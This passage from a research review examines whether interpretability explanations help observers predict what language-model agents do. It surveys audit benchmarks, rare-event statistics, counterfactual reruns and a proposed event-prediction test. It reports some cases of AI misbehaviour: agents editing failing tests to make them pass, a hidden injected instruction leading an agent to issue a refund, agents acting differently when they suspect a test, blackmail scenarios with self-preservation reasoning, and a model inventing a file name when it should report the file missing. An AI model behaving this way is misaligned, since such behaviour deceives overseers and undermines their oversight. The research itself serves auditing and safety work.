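Failure in both kinds of test is more informative. Sparse autoencoders did not improve predictions of planted or natural behaviour, and they added little in *AuditBench*. One that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on general data did not reliably help either. Sparse autoencoders succeeded mainly when they had been trained on the incriminating documents or when the audited model was one of the easier ones. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the current versions for a difficult audit.

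Researchers could also combine the two tests by having an agent name a behaviour and an observer use that answer to predict the target model's replies to new prompts. "Opposes AI regulation" might count as a correct answer in the game, but it would lead the observer to expect opposition whenever AI regulation comes up, when the planted behaviour appears only in discussions of specific laws.

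## Do prediction tests work for agents that act over many steps?

Researchers can test predictions of a single step in an agent's run, but there seems to be no published test of whether explanations help an observer predict a language-model agent over many steps. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading the results before deciding what to do next. According to the NeurIPS 2026 workshop *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, commercial agents such as Claude and Codex now run for hours or days.

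### What changes when a model acts

An agent usually has many ways to reach the same result. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven models on one task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. All eleven succeeded, but some took a short route and others a longer one. An observer who expected the short route could have predicted the result correctly while getting most of a model's steps wrong.

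An agent's actions also change what it sees next. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a benchmark called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code left by earlier fixes. An observer who mispredicts an early action may then predict later actions in a situation that never arises.

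Chance also affects the results more, because the tools' outputs can vary as well as the model's. Suppose an agent asks for permission in 60% of continuations from the same point and goes ahead without it in the other 40%. Even a perfect observer who has to answer yes or no will be right only 60% of the time. It is better to ask the observer for a probability and compare it with how often the agent asks for permission over many continuations.

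An observer can already learn a lot from a long transcript. An agent that has twice edited a failing test instead of fixing the code will probably do it again, and an explanation that it "wants the tests to pass" adds very little. But an observer can also miss the one line that matters in a long transcript. An explanation that points to this line could help, even though the information was already there.

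### Long sequences and rare events

Small errors add up quickly over a long run. Suppose an observer predicts each step with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent. The chance that it predicts 20 steps in a row correctly is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For 50 steps, the chance of predicting every step correctly is about 8%. To predict all 20 steps correctly in 90% of runs, the observer would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

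In practice, errors probably cluster in unusual runs, so more of the other runs are free of errors. In the extreme case, an observer with 95% accuracy per step could predict 95% of runs perfectly and get every step of the rest wrong. The calculation also assumes that the observer sees what happened at each step before predicting the next, which is easier than predicting the whole run from the start.

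Rare behaviour causes a different problem. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, an observer who always predicts "never" is right 99.9% of the time. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an agent shows a behaviour in an average of 1 in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999)). One example is not enough to test an explanation, and collecting 30 would take about 30,000 runs on average. Such rare behaviour can still matter, because an agent that people use a million times would show it about 1,000 times.

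### Predicting events instead of sequences

An auditor mainly needs to know whether an agent will exceed its permissions, for example by deleting files outside its own folder or sending an email without approval. The auditor rarely needs to know the order of the agent's steps, such as whether it will open the log before the settings file. An event prediction covers every sequence of actions in which the event happens, so the observer does not have to get each step right.

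Programs can often check the logs for such events. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) prefers fixed rules to a language model's judgement because the judge's errors add noise. But someone has to define the event in advance. An observer can also predict the event correctly while being wrong about how or why it will happen, so the test should include edits for which different reasons lead to different predictions.

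*PreAct-Bench* (2026) already uses event prediction. It tests how well a language model can read the start of an agent's run, in which every step looks harmless by itself, and predict whether the run will end in an unethical action. It doesn't test whether explanations improve these predictions, but researchers could adapt it by having the same observer predict each run with and without an explanation.

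### Explaining simulated vehicles

The closest thing to a full prediction test for agents comes from work on simulated driving. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that explains what vehicles do in a simulator. Planning algorithms control the vehicles, so the system being explained is not a language model. When a user asks about a vehicle's action, a language model runs up to ten rounds of queries on the simulator, in which it can, for example, remove another vehicle or make one stay in its lane. It then writes an explanation.

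In one scenario, a vehicle changed lanes to the left. The simulations showed that if it had stayed in its lane, it would have had to slow down for another vehicle merging in front of it. Without the merging vehicle, the first vehicle continued smoothly in its lane.

Gyevnár and colleagues had Claude 3.5 stand in for human observers and predict the vehicle's goal and next action in ten scenarios. Without an explanation, it was right about the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. The table shows its accuracy when it was given explanations written by five language models, either from the original scene alone or with AXIS.

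| Explaining model | Goal, scene alone | Goal, AXIS | Next action, scene alone | Next action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Compared with no explanation, AXIS raised accuracy on goals by 8 to 17 points for four of the models and lowered it by 6 points for the other. It clearly improved accuracy on next actions for only two models. Its advantage looks largest against explanations based on the scene alone, but several of those were worse than no explanation. Most of the figures have a standard error of about ten points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

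The comparison also favours AXIS because its figures are for the explanation from its best round, as rated by Claude 3.5, while a model that saw only the scene had no rounds to choose from. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that shorter explanations did better because the observer could more easily extract the goal and next action from them, which sounds like leakage. Ratings were again a poor guide to how well explanations helped the observer predict. With AXIS, o4-mini's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5 for correctness and GPT-4.1's only 3.2, but GPT-4.1's led to better predictions.

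### Single steps from agent transcripts

Karvonen and colleagues included some language-model agents in their counterfactual tests. About 9% of the transcripts in their main collection had tool calls or system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. These came from the datasets ToolACE (5.2% of the collection), SystemChat (2.5%) and Hermes (1.0%). Their finding that white-box tools did not improve predictions is based on the whole collection, so it is weak evidence about agents.

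One of their cases shows how an explanation could help an observer predict an agent's decisions. A model invented a file name for a tool call instead of pointing out that the file was missing. It did this because a rule in the system prompt to respond with "NO other text" kept it from mentioning the problem. When the researchers removed the rule, the model reported the missing file. An observer who knew this might expect the model to invent details in other tool calls under the same rule.

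A second collection came from Petri, the automated tester that also appears in *AuditBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and made up the tools' results in 173 scenarios, each run twice. Karvonen and colleagues cut every transcript at each of the target model's turns and treated each cut as a separate prompt. After dropping prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, they had 2,061 for Qwen3-8B and 1,732 for Qwen3.5-397B.

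The rest of their method then worked without changes, so researchers can run counterfactual tests on an agent's transcript. But each prediction covers only the next turn, so the test does not show whether an observer could predict the effect of an edit ten turns later, after the agent had acted in a real environment.

### Explaining runs that have already finished

Most work on explaining agents examines runs after they have finished. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent on TAU-bench and 33 runs of a web assistant on AssistantBench. GPT-5 read the record of each run without being told the result and marked six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's current state.

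On the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. It succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six kinds of fault to compare, the result is suggestive at best. Only two of the AssistantBench runs succeeded, too few to show much about what separates success from failure.

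Chaduvula and colleagues also used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to measure how much each fault contributed to a simple model's predictions of success. They found that SHAP could rank the faults overall but could not locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. Nobody in the study predicted what an agent would do next. GPT-5 read each run to the end before marking it, so its marks cannot show whether losing track of the state is an early warning of failure. A prediction test would check whether the marks from the first half of a run help an observer predict the rest.

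Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, try to find which earlier step led to an action. They reveal the run to the model one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the probability of the action:

gain from step i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If a step raises the probability of the agent's decision from 5% to 40%, the gain is log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. In one case, the researchers had told an agent to be extremely frugal, but it recommended a $1,000 chair. The step with the largest gain was a message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. This explanation clearly predicts that the agent would be less likely to recommend the chair without the message. The method has been tested on only eight runs, which the researchers constructed with one model.

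*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses ratings rather than prediction tests. It turns an agent's run into a report and a short narrative, which people and a language model score for faithfulness, completeness, language and overall satisfaction. Raters can check the report against the log, but they cannot tell from the log what caused each action.

### Do agents need new interpretability methods?

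Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper from 2026, argue that current methods of studying a model's internals cannot fully explain an agent's run. These methods work best for errors in a single output, such as an invalid command. They are less suited to errors that develop over several steps, such as drifting away from the original goal. Aghzal and colleagues identify three assumptions that tend to fail for agents:

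- Localizability is the assumption that a few components of the model, or a few parts of its input, are responsible for the behaviour. An agent's decision may depend on the task, its past actions and the current page all at once.
- Stationarity is the assumption that researchers can compare two nearly identical inputs. An agent's input grows with every step, and one different action can lead it to completely different pages.
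- The closed-system assumption is that everything relevant happens inside the model. In fact, the same computation can succeed or fail depending on the environment.

One case study examined web agents that try to use missing parts of a page. When researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that was not there. This kind of error affected 32.6% of 2,071 actions. The researchers tried strengthening and weakening various components of the model, but the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions.

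Counterfactuals were also hard to construct. To get matching pairs of valid and invalid actions, the researchers took the model's chosen action off the list of options. The model invented a page element in only 38% of these cases and otherwise chose another valid action. Once two runs differed by a single step, their later pages had little in common.

One result is more encouraging for prediction than the paper's conclusion. A probe trained on activations from before the model had written anything predicted, with an AUROC of 0.80, whether the model would invent an element. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe had found removed up to 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But both the probe and the shift worked much less well when the researchers changed the text format of the list of options. To show uplift, the probe would also have to beat an observer who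 had read the same page and history.

The case study examines one action at a time, so it is better evidence that single steps are hard to explain than that whole runs are. Aghzal and colleagues also answer the objection that testing behaviour is enough, arguing that such tests can miss rare failures and that researchers who knew how a model commits to a plan could watch for that commitment. Such monitoring is still a hope, and they call for a benchmark of agent failures with known causes, among other things.

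### Forecasts that do not need an explanation

An explanation of an agent may have to be judged against statistical forecasts. Fujikawa and colleagues gave 100 models the same 500 recorded ALFWorld runs and measured the probability each model assigned to each recorded action. They then predicted each model's success rate on new tasks from the results of models with similar probability patterns, without running it in the environment. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' real success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on model size.

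The method did less well in other environments. On a set of web tasks called MiniWoB++, size alone predicted success slightly better than any version of the method. The researchers also derived limits on the method's error in estimating how differently two agents behave. These limits grow with the length of the run, or with its square if the method scores whole runs instead of steps. The method predicts success rates and general similarity, so an auditor could not use it to predict what an agent will do in a particular case.

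A simple description of what a model believes can predict some individual decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a single belief from some of a model's responses and uses it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, though these were separate decisions rather than steps in a long run.

Knowing what an agent believes may not be enough to predict what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that move around a grid described in text. The agents often represented the state of the grid and the value of their options more reliably than their moves suggested. A white-box tool could therefore report correctly that an agent knows the best move, yet lead the observer to predict a move the agent does not make.

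### Returning to the moment of decision

To test a counterfactual on an agent, researchers have to return it to an earlier point, change one thing and let it continue. Shah's method does this by rerunning an agent many times from each step. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided to issue it.

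Rerunning from an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step may seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new attempt still changes the result, and calls this the point of commitment. Knowing this point would help in choosing when to ask for predictions, since predicting the refund after it is too easy. Shah has so far tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes, and it does not cover real tools with side effects, such as an email that can't be unsent.

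Saving and restoring an agent's environment can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. When they restored each state five times with the same random seed, the five copies always matched each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

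The saved files were identical, but they did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, so researchers need to compare a restored run with the original.

The final result was the same in every case because the script retried failed calls. Replay errors may therefore be less of a problem when observers predict events than when they predict exact sequences. But a real model might respond to a failed call in a way that changes the result, and this experiment could not measure how often that would happen.

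Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should rerun the agent from a restored state and report how closely the restored run matches the original. Several methods already do such reruns. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, changes single steps and reruns what follows, and it turned many failed runs on four benchmarks into successes. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, however, none of the methods they examined reports how closely the runs match. Their own experiments check parts of the proposal but do not apply it to a real agent.

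They also list four ways to edit an agent's history: correcting past errors, inserting new ones, replacing the history with neutral text of the same length, and attributing the same words to a different source. Changing the source can have a large effect. In an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. An explanation of an agent's mistake should help an observer predict effects of this size.

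### What reruns cost

Karvonen and colleagues spent $1 to $2 on each investigation, not including the cost of running the target model, whose replies were at most 500 tokens long. With an agent, running the target could easily become the main expense.

Chaduvula and colleagues' 50 airline runs cost $11.36 and their 33 web runs cost $14.15, or about 23 and 43 cents per run. At those rates, an investigation with ten edits, each rerun 30 times, would cost roughly $68 for the airline agent and $129 for the web agent. A good chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour would require 3,000 runs, which would cost roughly $680 for the airline agent and $1,290 for the web agent. These tasks were short, and an agent that works for hours would cost far more.

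Fewer reruns would save money but make the results less certain. If an event happens half the time, the standard error of its estimated rate is about 9 percentage points with 30 reruns and about 16 with 10.

Researchers could also train a model to predict the results of the reruns. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) does this for models that reason before answering. The forecaster uses a single example of a model's reasoning to predict how often the model would repeat its answer and which parts of the prompt influenced that answer. If this also worked for agents, researchers could use it to decide which cases to rerun. They would still need reruns to check the forecasts.

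*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of many queries is to produce a rare behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. The forecast can warn a developer that a behaviour will appear, but it does not explain why.

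*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of finding rare examples more efficiently. The exact answers it uses for comparison come from sampling 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total. This was possible because the model was very small and its replies were short. Running a capable agent a billion times would be infeasible.

### Recognising tests and hiding reasons

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, an observer may learn to predict only how it behaves in tests. Starting from real transcripts would make the setting more convincing, although simulated tools could still reveal that it is a test. Researchers could also run the same decision with and without the signs of a test, then check whether an explanation helps observers predict any difference in the agent's behavior. This comparison would not detect suspicion that the agent has in both versions.

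An agent's written reasoning may also misrepresent what drives its actions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reran models from different points in their reasoning. In scenarios where an agent could resort to blackmail, sentences about preserving itself had little effect on whether it did. An observer who took those sentences as the reason would overestimate the effect of removing them. Macar and colleagues also found that hints a model didn't mention could gradually influence its reasoning, and that the influence continued after the hints were gone.

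Prediction tests do not require the agent to write down its real reasons, because they score predictions against what the agent does. When the transcript reveals less, a white-box tool has more room to improve an observer's predictions. Agents with little written reasoning are therefore a good place to look for uplift, but the lack of written reasoning does not make existing tools better at finding the causes of an agent's decisions.

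### A possible test for agents

Researchers could combine these methods into a test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict an event:

1. Choose an event that a program can detect, such as an agent changing a file it has no permission to change.
2. Save the agent's state at several points before the event could happen, and check that restored runs match the original.
3. Continue from each point many times, with the original history and with one edit to it. Include edits that seem important but make no difference.
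4. Ask observers for the probability of the event in each version, with the transcript alone and with the explanation added.
5. Compare the two sets of predictions, with separate results for points close to the event and points long before it.

Earlier studies have tried most of these steps separately, but the complete test is only a proposal. It would work best for events that happen fairly often. To test rare events, researchers would have to include more examples than occur naturally and then adjust the results to the real rate. At that rate, false alarms could far outnumber the harmful runs that the observer catches.
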